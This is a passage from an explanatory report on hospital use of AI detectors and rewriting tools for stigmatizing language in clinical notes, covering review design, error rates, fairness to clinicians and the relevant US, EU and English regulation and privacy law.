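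One person should confirm the flags and another should judge the care. The second reviewer should work mainly from orders, test results and medication lists, because the wording in the narrative notes might sway them. They should also receive charts without flags, mixed in and unmarked. Otherwise the hospital will learn how often patients with flags miss treatments but not whether they miss more than other patients, and it could mistake an ordinary failure for evidence of stigma.

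Mr. Hall's reviewer would check whether he met the criteria for a transplant evaluation, whether anyone offered him one, and why he ran out of diuretics. If he met the criteria but nobody offered him an evaluation, and he ran out because the bus route made it hard to reach the pharmacy, he needs a referral and a pharmacy that delivers. Neither requires a flag on his record, and the hospital can delete the flag once the review is over.

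## Changing the note and judging its author

The review of Mr. Hall's care did not change the sentence in his note or involve the doctor who wrote it. A hospital could also use its detector to reword notes or to count how often each clinician's notes are flagged. Mistakes in these uses do more harm than mistakes in a review, because a bad rewrite can remove a fact from the record and a few wrong flags can damage a nurse's standing with a manager.

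### Suggested wording and automatic replacement

Software can suggest different wording, which the author accepts, edits or ignores. It can also replace the wording automatically, and the author may notice the change only when signing the note, or not at all.

Suppose a night nurse writes that a patient with diabetes "refused insulin twice overnight". Huang and colleagues list "refused" as a marker of blame. In *Identification and Analysis of Context Specific Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Notes*, Lai, Muniyappa and colleagues include "refuse" among their terms and recommend adding a dictionary to the record software that flags such words and suggests alternatives as clinicians type.

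The morning doctor needs to know the fact the word refers to, which is that the patient missed two doses of insulin. If his blood sugar is high at breakfast and she doesn't know this, she may decide that his usual dose is too small and raise it. His blood sugar could then fall dangerously low once he starts accepting insulin again.

| Wording | What the morning doctor learns | What is missing or wrong |
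|---|---|---|
| "Refused insulin twice overnight" | Staff offered two doses and he took neither | The reason, and the verb makes him sound defiant |
| "Declined insulin twice overnight" | The same | The reason |
| "Did not receive insulin overnight" | He had no insulin | The number of doses, and whether he turned them down or the nurse forgot |
| "Had difficulty with insulin overnight" | Something went wrong | Whether he took any |
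| "Declined insulin at 9 p.m. and 3 a.m. because he had not eaten and feared low blood sugar" | The doses, the times and the reason | Nothing she needs |

Replacing "refused" with "declined" makes the note more polite and leaves the number of doses unchanged. But Huang and colleagues define blame partly by the omission of "contextual or systemic barriers to care", and "declined" omits the reason just as "refused" does. "Declined" is also on the word list that Zhou and colleagues used at Irvine, so a detector built on that list would flag the replacement.

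No program can produce the last row from the nurse's original sentence without inventing a reason. The nurse can, if the software asks her "Did the patient say why?" while she still remembers. *Efficient Detection* proposes a similar "reflective checkpoint", an alert that would explain how a term such as "aggressive" may affect the patient and leave the choice of words to the clinician.

Automatic replacement is safest for a short list of labels that have an exact equivalent. For example, "patient with sickle cell disease" can replace "sickler" without losing clinical information. Even then, the software has to leave quotations unchanged, or the note will misreport what the patient said.

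### What a rating of 9.6 out of 10 measures

In *Identifying and Characterizing Bias at Scale in Clinical Notes* (2024), Apakama, Nguyen and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York used GPT-4 to find biased wording and suggest unbiased alternatives. They gave it definitions of four kinds of biased language: discrediting, judgmental, stereotyping, and stigmatizing or labeling. Of 50,000 emergency department notes from 2023, one per patient, GPT-4 flagged 3,229 (6.5%).

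Two emergency clinicians who co-wrote the paper scored the suggestions from 0 (much worse) through 5 (no change) to 10 (much improved). The average was 9.6, with 9.83 for judgmental language, 9.61 for discrediting language and 9.47 for stigmatizing labels.

The scale measures whether the language improved, not whether the revision kept the clinical facts. In one note that GPT-4 flagged, a man has hurt his hip in a fall and "has been snorting and injecting heroin to cope with pain". GPT-4 labelled the phrase judgmental. A revision such as "has been using substances to manage his pain" would sound kinder, and a reviewer scoring only the language might give it a 10. But injecting drugs can cause an infection in the hip joint, so a doctor who reads only the revision could miss a reason to test for one.

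No patients scored the suggestions, the clinicians who wrote the notes did not decide whether to accept them, and nobody tested whether later readers treated patients differently. Apakama and colleagues write that they want the suggestions to show clinicians other ways of phrasing things and prompt them to think about their own, not to alter notes directly.

A rewriting tool can improve only the phrases it finds, and GPT-4 probably found fewer than the paper's headline sensitivity of 95% suggests. The two reviewers checked 250 charts, half of which GPT-4 had flagged. The published percentages imply these counts:

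| | Biased, according to reviewers | Not biased | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged by GPT-4 | 105 | 20 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 120 | 125 |

GPT-4 caught 105 of the 110 biased charts in this sample (95%). But on the wards it flagged only 3,229 notes and left 46,771 unflagged. If 4% of the unflagged notes were biased, as in the sample, it missed about 1,870 biased notes and caught about 2,710, for a sensitivity of about 59%. This estimate is based on only five missed charts, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The reviewers also weren't blinded when they labelled the notes, which may have raised GPT-4's scores.

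A smaller study at Columbia University did assess accuracy. According to Columbia Nursing, Zhihong Zhang and colleagues gave ChatGPT 140 notes from two urban hospitals, and its rewrites scored between 2.7 and 3.0 out of 3 for being respectful while preserving medical accuracy. But it caught only about half of the stigmatizing language. The notes averaged two instances each, so a tool that rewrote them automatically would typically fix one and leave the other. Readers who knew that the hospital removed such language might then take the remaining phrase as a considered judgment.

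### The ENGAGE project

The most developed plan for a rewriting tool is ENGAGE, a Columbia-led project for home-care nurses with federal funding. Its protocol, *Identifying and Reducing Stigmatizing Language in Home Health Care*, has four aims:

1. Work out which language to avoid, from interviews with about 35 nurses and 35 patients and from about 10,000 notes. Two nurses, a social worker and a patient from a minority group label each note.
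2. Compare three ways of detecting that language automatically.
3. Measure how often it appears in notes about patients of different races and ethnicities, using the records of about half a million patients.
4. Find the best way to rewrite it, and build that into a tool that nurses can use.

The fourth aim is to compare three methods of rewriting stigmatizing sentences. The simplest replaces words using a list of synonyms. "Delete, retrieve, and generate" removes the stigmatizing part of a sentence and composes a new version. The third has a language model rephrase the sentence. Each method will produce four versions of each sentence in a test set. A panel of five people will pick the best versions, and a second panel, including nurses and a patient, will rate them.

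The raters judge how far the method removed the stigma from each sentence and how far it changed the meaning. This is a better test than Mount Sinai's because a rewrite can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, the interview guide includes the phrase "claims smoking cessation, but ashtray still noted on nightstand". Replacing "claims" with "reports" removes the disparaging tone and keeps the mention of the ashtray. A method that treats the whole second half as an expression of doubt might delete that mention. If the patient has oxygen equipment at home, the next nurse needs to know about the ashtray because of the risk of fire.

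The project has been slow. By August 2025 it had enrolled 13 participants, and work on the rewriting tool, planned for May 2026 to April 2027, had not begun. *2026 Active Projects* (2026), a list from VNS Health, a New York home-care organization and study partner, shows ENGAGE as active in February 2026. The listed goal is to "design and pilot-test" the system, and the end date is November 30, 2028, 19 months later than the protocol's. No results for the rewriting methods appear to be public. The protocol names GPT-3 as one candidate model, so the team will presumably have to update its choices before the comparison can be very informative.

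### Words that the software wrote

Before a hospital changes wording in a clinician's note or holds it against the clinician, it should check that the clinician wrote it. Hirshman, Hamilton and colleagues (2025), in *Stigmatizing and affirming provider language in medical records on hospitalized patients*, studied 48 patients with opioid use disorder who stayed at Duke University Hospital for at least 28 days. Two reviewers read each patient's admission and discharge notes, 96 in all, and found 434 instances of stigmatizing language and 47 of affirming language. Drop-down categories and diagnosis codes accounted for 34% of the stigmatizing language.

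The software contributed about 1.5 instances per note and the clinician three. The software's share would probably be lower in notes about other conditions, because old terms such as "abuse" are especially common in addiction codes. Still, a detector that attributed all the language to the note's author would have overstated these clinicians' contribution by about half.

Hirshman and colleagues call for changes to the record system and to the codes themselves. A hospital can edit its own drop-down menus and can often choose the wording its software displays beside a code, though it can't rewrite an international code set. One person can remove a phrase from a menu, and it stops appearing in later notes without alerts or effort from clinicians.

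If the hospital edits the menus in the same month as it trains its staff, the count of stigmatizing phrases could fall by a third even if the training did nothing. Copied text and AI drafts also make it harder to tell what a clinician wrote. Some of Irvine's AI drafts contained listed terms before any clinician had edited them. If the record software stores where each piece of text came from, the hospital can run the detector separately on what the clinician typed.

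### Four flags for a blameless author

Even a detector that reads only typed text will flag clinicians who have done nothing wrong. The fine-tuned model that Sethi and colleagues tested on Wisconsin notes wrongly flagged an estimated 1.3% of harmless notes. A doctor who writes 300 notes without a single stigmatizing phrase would therefore collect

300 × 0.013 = 3.9

flags on average. The chance of collecting none is 0.987³⁰⁰, or about 2%. Other authors of 300 notes compare as follows, using the sensitivity of 97% and the prevalence of 0.72% from the Wisconsin notes:

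| Author of 300 notes | Stigmatizing notes | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Total flags |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Blameless | 0 | 0 | 3.9 | about 4 |
| Average | 2.2 | 2.1 | 3.9 | about 6 |
| Five times the average | 10.8 | 10.5 | 3.8 | about 14 |

The totals vary by chance. About one blameless author in five would get six or more flags, at least as many as the average author gets. In a hospital with 200 blameless authors, about nine would get eight or more. A manager who called in everyone with eight or more flags would find some real offenders, but would also accuse about nine people of something they had not done.

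Reading every flag before counting it removes this problem. If 200 clinicians get six flags each, one person can read all 1,200 in only about ten hours, at 30 seconds a flag. But each clinician would have so few confirmed flags that the differences between them would still be mostly chance. If all 200 wrote stigmatizing notes at the same underlying rate, averaging two each, about 27 of them would have none and about ten would have five or more. Ranking them would be meaningless. The count can reliably identify only clinicians who are far above the rest or who stay high over several periods.

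A clinician's flag count also depends on which patients they see. In the Mount Sinai study, GPT-4 flagged 27.0% of notes about homeless patients and 5.5% of notes about others. Suppose two doctors each write 300 notes, and both write about each group of patients as their average colleague does. If 15 of the first doctor's notes are about homeless patients, she would get about 20 flags. The second doctor, with 90 such notes, would get about 36. Working nights would also raise a doctor's flag count, since GPT-4 flagged 9.6% of overnight notes and 5.3% of daytime ones.

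Gogia and colleagues found similar differences between settings in New York's public hospitals. Their nine terms appeared in 1.0% of inpatient notes but 0.1% of outpatient notes. The rate was highest, at 1.7%, in notes by social workers, counselors and psychologists, whose patients often had behavioral health needs. Ranking clinicians by how often they use these terms would put those who care for the most stigmatized patients at the bottom.

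A hospital could adjust for this by comparing each clinician with colleagues who see similar patients. This is fairer to clinicians, but it can be unfair to patients. If a whole emergency department writes harshly about homeless people, every doctor there will look normal after the adjustment. The department's unadjusted rate of flagged notes would reveal the problem. Chance also affects a department's rate less than a single clinician's, because the department has more flags. Comparing a department with its own past avoids most of the problem of differing patients, as long as its mix of patients stays about the same.

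### Private feedback and accountability

According to Medical Xpress (2023), an earlier study of home-care notes by Maxim Topaz, the lead researcher on ENGAGE, recommended targeted training for clinicians who often use stigmatizing language. It also recommended training clinicians to spend more productive time with patients who don't follow instructions or refuse to manage their own care. The second recommendation treats the wording partly as a result of difficult visits, which a score would not make easier.

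An unreliable detector is better suited to giving doctors private feedback than to appraising them. A doctor can dismiss a wrong flag received in private and has little reason to try to evade the detector, but would have to answer for the same flag in an appraisal.

The evidence that training changes notes is thin. Konnayil, Varanasi and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Shape Care*, ran a one-hour workshop for 69 first-year medical students at Stony Brook University. Afterward, the students were better at picking out biased wording in invented cases. The study had no control group, the cases used before and after the workshop may have differed in difficulty, and nobody looked at the students' later notes. Joiner, Agapiou and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting Stigma-Free Language in Type 2 Diabetes Care Among Primary Care Clinicians*, randomized clinicians, but their trial was small and didn't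 measure what the clinicians later wrote.

Supporters of accountability can point to the limits of voluntary training and private feedback. Only half of the Stony Brook class attended the workshop, and the students who stayed away may have needed it more. A clinician can ignore private feedback indefinitely, and the patients harmed have no say. Hospitals already hold clinicians responsible for late or incomplete notes, so exempting notes that insult people would be odd.

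The disagreement depends partly on how stigmatizing language is distributed among clinicians, which hospitals could measure. If a few clinicians write most of the stigmatizing notes, it makes sense to address them individually. Individual scores will miss most of the language if it is spread thinly across the staff or recurs in certain patients' notes regardless of who writes them. Apakama and colleagues did not examine how the biased terms were distributed among writers. In the Boston intensive care records, stigmatizing labels clustered more by patient than by clinician, which favors training whole teams and correcting old text before anyone copies it again.

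Hospitals can combine approaches, sending confirmed flags privately to authors and publishing rates by department, with managers answering for templates and training. Individual clinicians should face consequences only after a patient complains or the same confirmed wording continues despite feedback. Even then, someone should first read the notes in full and give the clinician a chance to explain the wording. A hospital that wants to use scores in appraisals also has to consider employment law.

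### The objection that cleaner wording hides bias

Changing the words in a note may not change the attitude behind them. A doctor who doubts a man in a sickle cell pain crisis might write that he "insists" his pain is 10 out of 10. If the software changed "insists" to "reports", the doctor would still doubt him and still order the weaker drug, but the note would look respectful. The patient reading it would have less reason to complain, and a researcher looking for bias would find nothing. Beach and colleagues could measure doubt about Black patients' credibility only because clinicians had written it down. Apakama and colleagues accept part of this objection: "Simply changing the language does not address the underlying biases."

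Rewording a note can protect the patient when other people use it, even if the author's opinion hasn't changed. Stigmatizing wording led both Goddu's trainees and Huang's LLMs to choose less intensive treatment, and having the LLMs clean the text first helped little. Scroggins and colleagues argue that removing stigmatizing language may not fully remove the bias but can interrupt the harm that follows from it.

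The wording can also hurt patients directly. Boston University's *Among Pregnant Patients with Substance Use Disorder, Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Notes* (2026) describes a survey in which 407 women with a history of substance use disorder and pregnancy answered questions about two hypothetical notes. Of these women, 79% said that the words clinicians write in their records affect how they feel. According to the announcement's title, such language undermines willingness to engage in care. Stated willingness is weaker evidence than missed appointments would be, but missing an appointment can be dangerous for these patients.

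The reply justifies better wording but doesn't address the worry about lost evidence. That worry applies most to automatic replacement, since a suggestion at least shows the word to the person who chose it. A hospital could also keep the original wording in a restricted log for auditors, though clinicians may reasonably want a promise that managers won't use the log in appraisals.

Once a rewriting tool is running, the number of stigmatizing phrases becomes a poor measure of bias, so the hospital has to measure care directly. For sickle cell pain, it could compare the doses that doctors order and the time to the first dose before and after launch. If patients still wait just as long for the same weak drug, the hospital has a problem that it can't detect from the improved notes.

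## What guidance and law require

No regulator appears to have written rules specifically for detectors of stigmatizing language. General rules on medical devices, discrimination, employment and privacy can still apply, depending mainly on how the hospital uses the flags.

Suppose a hospital buys one detector and puts it to three uses: a quarterly audit, alerts on drafts, and an input to its emergency triage program. The software is the same each time, but its legal position is not:

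| Use | Medical device in the US? | US discrimination rule on decision tools | High risk under the EU's AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of whole departments | No | Probably doesn't apply | No |
| Audit of named clinicians | No | Probably doesn't apply | Yes, as monitoring of workers |
| Alert on a draft | No, if it concerns only wording | Unclear | No, unless managers use it to judge authors |
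| Input to triage | Yes, as part of the triage program | Applies | Yes, as emergency triage |

### When a detector becomes a medical device

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges that intent from the product's labeling, advertising and function. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that even low-risk software can come under FDA oversight if its maker's claims suggest clinical decision-making or time-critical use.

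A detector used for audits is not a medical device, because counting phrases for managers does not treat patients. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 also separately excludes hospital administrative software from the definition of a device. An alert that reads "'Insists' may cast doubt on the patient. Consider 'reports'" is not a device either, because its advice is about wording.

Now suppose the vendor adds a line to the alert: "This patient's pain may be undertreated. Consider reassessing his dose." The tool now supports a treatment decision, and it stays outside the FDA's authority only if it meets all four criteria in the Cures Act:

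1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals from a laboratory test or sensor.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's discharge summary or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or offers recommendations, without replacing the professional's judgment.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

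The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. A detector meets the first because it reads only text. The second is harder to meet because the FDA counts something as medical information about a patient only if "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed research, support its relevance to care. A discharge summary qualifies, but a stigma flag may not, since most of the evidence that wording changes treatment comes from invented patients, and there is no accepted guideline for adjusting a dose in response to a flag.

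In one example, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It does intend to regulate the same software if the maker adds genetic data with no established relevance to the recommendation. A vendor that adds stigma flags to a risk score would have trouble explaining how they differ from that genetic data.

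Triage also fails the fourth criterion. The FDA considers professionals facing a critical, time-sensitive decision unlikely to have time to check the basis for a recommendation. The heart-risk software, for instance, becomes a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Software can be a device even if it works only from text. The agency gives the example of a program that uses a radiologist's written findings and other information from admission to indicate whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major center, without analyzing the scan itself.

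Strictly, the device in the third use is the triage program, and the stigma flag is one of its inputs. But a vendor that advertised its detector for triage would probably make the detector a device too. Manufacturers of such devices usually need FDA clearance before selling them.

Device status also affects how a vendor can change its model. Under FDA guidance that became final in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A triage vendor could use such a plan to retrain its program on recent notes. These rules don't cover a detector that isn't a device, so its vendor can replace the underlying LLM at any time unless the hospital's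 contract forbids it.

The four criteria are law, but the FDA's interpretation of them is guidance, which is not binding and can change quickly. The agency replaced its 2022 guidance on January 6, 2026, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), and reissued the new version with minor corrections on January 29. Between those dates, it withdrew a separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026), but the January 29 document still lists that guidance among the policies that apply. In August, the agency published a discussion paper on the risks and promise of generative AI in patient care and asked for comments, according to Reuter's *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (2026).

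### Discrimination and the vanishing model card

A US hospital that takes federal money, as nearly all do, must also follow Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programs. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", meaning any tool, automated or not, that a hospital uses to support clinical decisions. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of these tools use inputs that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

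The rule covers triage but not administrative tools that have no bearing on patients' care, so it probably doesn't cover the audit. The alert is somewhere in between, because it changes the record and not the treatment, but the next clinician treats the patient partly from that record. A cautious hospital would assume the rule applies to the alert, since it would mainly have to check error rates for each group of patients, and it needs those figures anyway.

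A stigma flag can carry some information about race, because clinicians write doubting language more often about Black patients. The rule's general ban on discriminating through decision tools still applies to a triage program that uses the flag, even if the hospital concludes that it has nothing to declare because the flag does not itself measure race. An LLM that reads whole notes will also receive the patient's race directly whenever a clinician has typed it.

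Hospitals are about to lose a source of information for these checks. Since January 2025, developers of certified record software have had to publish 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply, a list often called a model card. The attributes include intended use, target patients, known risks, training data and external validation, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026). Developers have also had to manage the risks of those tools. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the October rule known as HTI-5, removes both duties from December 28, 2026. It also removes the duty to keep the attributes and risk management up to date, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026).

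Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists ONC's three reasons for the change: clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the discrimination rule. Most of the public comments opposed the change, and some pointed out that the cards' real readers are the hospital staff who buy and oversee software.

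The first reason is probably true but irrelevant, for the reason the commenters gave. The third reason is weak for a stigma detector. The FDA doesn't regulate the detector unless it supports care, and the discrimination rule puts the duty on the hospital, which now has no federal right to the vendor's figures.

The loss is limited, though, because the 31 attributes applied only to tools that came with certified record software. A hospital that prompts an LLM itself, or buys a detector from a separate company, never had a model card.

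### The European list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act sorts systems by use, and its heaviest duties apply to those it calls high-risk. An annex lists high-risk uses, including monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behavior, and triaging emergency patients. The duties for listed uses start on December 2, 2027. The duties for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices, start on August 2, 2028. Amendments adopted in 2026 set both dates, replacing earlier ones.

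An audit is the least regulated of the three uses in the United States. The EU AI Act, however, treats an audit that scores named clinicians as high-risk worker monitoring, even though no patient's care depends on it. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose little risk, such as those that only improve work a person has already finished. These audits can't use that exemption because it excludes systems that profile people, and automatically evaluating someone's performance at work is profiling. A report that gives only department totals has a much stronger case for not being high-risk, provided managers can't trace the flags back to individuals.

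The United States has no federal equivalent. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell employees when they use AI in decisions about discipline, promotion or discharge, so a hospital there could not add flag counts to its appraisals without telling staff.

The Act also bans systems that infer workers' emotions. The European Commission reads the ban as limited to biometric data such as faces and voices, so it doesn't cover a program that looks for contempt in the text of a doctor's notes. The ban might matter for an ambient scribe, which records the clinician's voice.

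### A named owner and local testing

Most of the advice on running AI in hospitals is voluntary. In the United States, the main document is *Guidance on Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. The Joint Commission, the country's largest hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry and academic group, issued it together on September 17, 2025 (CHAI, 2025). Its seven elements are governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Yoo, Ratican and colleagues) describes it as non-binding. It covers hospital AI in general, so it applies to a detector in all three uses.

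The guidance recommends a formal governance team, according to *5 Fast Facts* (2025), a summary by the Hospital and Healthsystem Association of Pennsylvania (HAP). Duane Morris' *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Issue Guidance on Provider Use* (2025) adds that people with technical experience should fill the key roles. A team overseeing a stigma detector also needs someone who can judge whether "complains of" belongs in the definition of stigmatizing language, which a data scientist is no better placed to do than a patient.

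In June 2026, CHAI published playbooks on subjects such as oversight committees, impact assessments and vendor supervision, and the Joint Commission launched a certification in the responsible use of AI. The certification is voluntary, as Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) notes, and open to hospitals and health systems. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, assessors look at five areas of governance and do not evaluate individual AI products or decide which uses are appropriate. A certified hospital could therefore be using a detector that is wrong two times out of three. The certification still has some value because it shows that the hospital has a committee that could discover the problem.

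Europe and England are stricter about who is responsible for these tools. The EU's AI Act requires hospitals that use high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In England, the health service's clinical safety standard, DCB0160, requires organizations that deploy health software to have a registered clinician as clinical safety officer and to document hazards before launch. NHS England's April 2025 guidance on ambient scribes applies this standard to scribes. It also treats scribes that use generative AI to summarize consultations as likely to be medical devices, which is stricter than the American regulators' position. The guidance doesn't cover detectors, but DCB0160 applies to other health software too, so an alert built into an English hospital's record system would probably need its own safety case.

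Nobody in the United States requires a hospital to test a detector on its own notes if the detector isn't a device. Even for devices, the FDA reviews the manufacturer's evidence and lets each hospital decide whether to repeat the tests. The AI Act puts most of the testing on the provider, its term for the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The hospital, as deployer, has to use the system as instructed and make sure the input data it controls are relevant and representative enough for the purpose. If a vendor built its detector on delivery notes, a hospital using it on psychiatric notes would have trouble meeting that duty without a local test.

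### Human oversight

Under US law, clinical decision-support software can stay outside the medical device rules only if clinicians can check its reasoning, which gives vendors a strong reason to make that reasoning visible. The FDA recommends that vendors identify the intended users and patients, describe in plain language how the algorithm works and what data it learned from, report the results of validation studies, and flag any information missing for the patient being assessed.

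In one FDA example, software reads a patient's record and latest mammogram report and lists options for follow-up. The maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the decision isn't urgent. The FDA still classes it as a device, because the clinician can't see which information from the record it used, how the training cases were distributed across sites and ethnic groups, or which factors most influenced the recommendation.

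Under the same test, a hospital has a legal reason to show the phrase, the definition and the detector's record on similar patients if it wants an alert to suggest changes in care. It has no such legal duty for an alert that concerns only wording.

The AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk uses. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. These requirements cover most of what experiments on automation bias suggest reviewers need, except time, which the Act leaves to the hospital as part of the "necessary support" it must give them. Someone who feels harmed by a significant decision that relied on a listed system can also ask the hospital to explain the system's part in it. This right would cover a patient moved down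 the queue by a triage program and a doctor disciplined over flagged notes.

### Monitoring and incident reports

Once HTI-5 takes effect, no federal rule will require the developer of a predictive tool that isn't a device to keep checking it after launch. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend ongoing quality monitoring, and Digital Health Insights (2025) mentions CHAI's Model Card as a way to collect the information for it. The EU will require monitoring for high-risk uses. A hospital will have to follow the provider's monitoring instructions, suspend the system if it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

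The World Health Organization goes further in its 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models, a class of AI that includes current LLMs. It recommends that governments require independent audits after release for models deployed on a large scale, with public results broken down by characteristics such as age, race and disability. The guidance considers clerical uses such as documenting and summarizing visits, so tools that read notes fall within its scope. It advises governments, companies and health services but creates no duty for any hospital.

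A Medicare pilot shows why keeping records matters. In WISeR, which covers six states, private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare will approve a treatment in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests and that clinician review raised the figure to 84%, which means reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests the AI had not. In the first three months, the agency that runs Medicare also sent compliance demands to four of its six vendors over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. The public knows this only because the agency kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to get them. A hospital that logs which flags its clinicians dismissed would have the same kind of evidence about its detector.

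In the United States, whether a hospital must report an incident depends on whether the tool involved is a medical device. Hospitals must report, within ten working days, any death or serious injury that a medical device may have caused or contributed to. For other incidents, the Joint Commission and CHAI recommend voluntary reports.

Incident reporting rules leave a gap around software that rewrites notes, the use most likely to damage a record. Suppose the software removes two missed insulin doses from the night nurse's note, and the morning doctor then orders too much insulin. The FDA's device reporting rule doesn't apply because the tool isn't a device under the agency's approach. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents probably doesn't apply either, because the tool probably isn't high-risk under the Act. The hospital's medication-error reporting system should catch the overdose,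 but the form probably doesn't include a question about whether software reworded the note. A hospital can add that question and require the vendor by contract to investigate such cases.

### What patients are told and can see

No US federal rule requires a hospital to tell patients that a program scans their notes for wording, though the Joint Commission and CHAI recommend transparency to patients. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 requires health care providers to disclose the use of AI in relation to a patient's care or treatment, which clearly covers triage and perhaps the alert. The AI Act will require hospitals to inform people when a listed high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them, which covers triage. It also requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

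Patients may also have a right to see the flags. Under the federal privacy rule, they can obtain the records that a hospital uses to make decisions about them, and the information-blocking rule covers the same records in electronic form. A flag that moves a patient up or down the triage queue is part of such a decision, but the right of access doesn't extend to quality-improvement records that nobody uses for decisions about individuals, such as a flag that feeds only a quarterly count. A flag that started a review of one patient's care, as in Mr. Hall's case, is harder to classify. The hospital should decide how to treat such flags before launch, since a patient who finds an unexplained entry reading "stigmatizing: 0.83" may reasonably take it as a statement about them.

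### Notes sent to an outside model

In the United States, the main privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It lets a hospital use notes without the patient's consent for treatment, payment and "health care operations". These operations include assessing quality and reviewing clinicians' performance, so HIPAA allows both kinds of audit. It protects patients' information but gives clinicians no say in how managers use their notes.

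When the LLM runs on another company's computers, that company becomes the hospital's "business associate". The two must sign an agreement that limits what the company does with the notes and requires it to protect them and report breaches. A doctor who pastes a note into a public chatbot without such an agreement has disclosed the patient's information unlawfully, even if the doctor only wanted help with wording.

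Even with the agreement in place, a hospital sharing notes for operations must limit what it shares to the minimum necessary, which favors sending a short passage over a whole note. But a detector often needs the surrounding text to judge a word like "difficult", so the hospital has to find out how much context its detector uses. LLM companies may keep copies of prompts for a time to check for misuse, so the contract should specify how long. It should also forbid the company from training its own models on the notes. If the agreement allows it, a company may remove the identifying details and use the remaining text for its own purposes, because HIPAA no longer covers properly de-identified text.

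Identifying details are hard to remove from free text. HIPAA's simpler method requires the removal of 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and any place smaller than a state, with a limited exception for the first digits of a zip code. If a program finds 99% of identifiers and each note contains ten, roughly 960 of every 10,000 notes would still contain at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%). The remark that makes a note stigmatizing can also identify the patient by itself, particularly if it describes an argument that many people on the ward overheard.

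Tools that detect terms like "substance abuse" are built to read addiction records, which need extra care. Federal rules known as 42 CFR Part 2 protect the records of federally assisted addiction treatment programs more strictly than HIPAA protects other notes. The rules require a written agreement with an outside contractor and restrict the use of the records against the patient in legal proceedings.

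In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health information as a special category of data. A hospital needs a legal basis for processing it, a contract with the company that runs the model, and usually an assessment of the privacy risks before it starts. NHS England also asks for this assessment in its scribe guidance. Unlike HIPAA, the GDPR also protects clinicians, because a flag attached to a named author is personal data about that author. A European doctor could ask to see the flags on their notes and have mistakes corrected.

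Running the model inside the hospital avoids many of these problems. The fine-tuned detector that Sethi and colleagues tested is small enough to run on a single modern graphics card. The hospital still has to control who sees the flags and secure the logs, which will gather the most embarrassing sentences from its records in one place.

### Who answers when something goes wrong

For a detector that isn't a device, the vendor's duties in the United States come mostly from the contract and, if the vendor handles notes, from HIPAA. Nonalgorithmic suggests writing the 31 abandoned attributes into the purchase agreement and asking for them again with every model update. That is sensible advice for a large hospital, but a small one may lack the bargaining power. The hospital could also write in the error figures it needs, which the 31 attributes didn't guarantee, and the right to test a new version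 before it goes live.

The hospital is responsible for choosing the tool, checking it under the discrimination rule, and what managers do with the results. NHS England's scribe guidance warns NHS organizations that they may still be liable for claims arising from a supplier's product. A vendor's promise to pay damages can shift the cost, but the hospital still has a duty to the patient.

Clinicians are responsible for the notes they sign. If a nurse accepts a suggested rewrite that leaves out the fact that two doses of insulin were missed, her licensing board is unlikely to excuse her because the software proposed it. That is fair if she saw the original and the suggestion side by side, but much less fair if the software replaced her words automatically and she had 40 seconds to sign. A hospital that sets up its system that way should accept more of the blame.

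Responsibility can also shift when a hospital changes how it uses the tool. Under the AI Act, a hospital that puts a system sold for a low-risk purpose to a high-risk use legally becomes its provider and takes on the developer's duties for risk management, testing and documentation. If a hospital bought its detector for department audits and a manager later connects the flags to the triage program, the hospital would have to prove that a tool it didn't build is safe, possibly without access to the training data. In the United States, the same change would turn an unregulated word counter into part of a medical device. Because such a change can be as simple as adding one column to a data feed, the committee that owns the detector should have to approve every new recipient of its flags.
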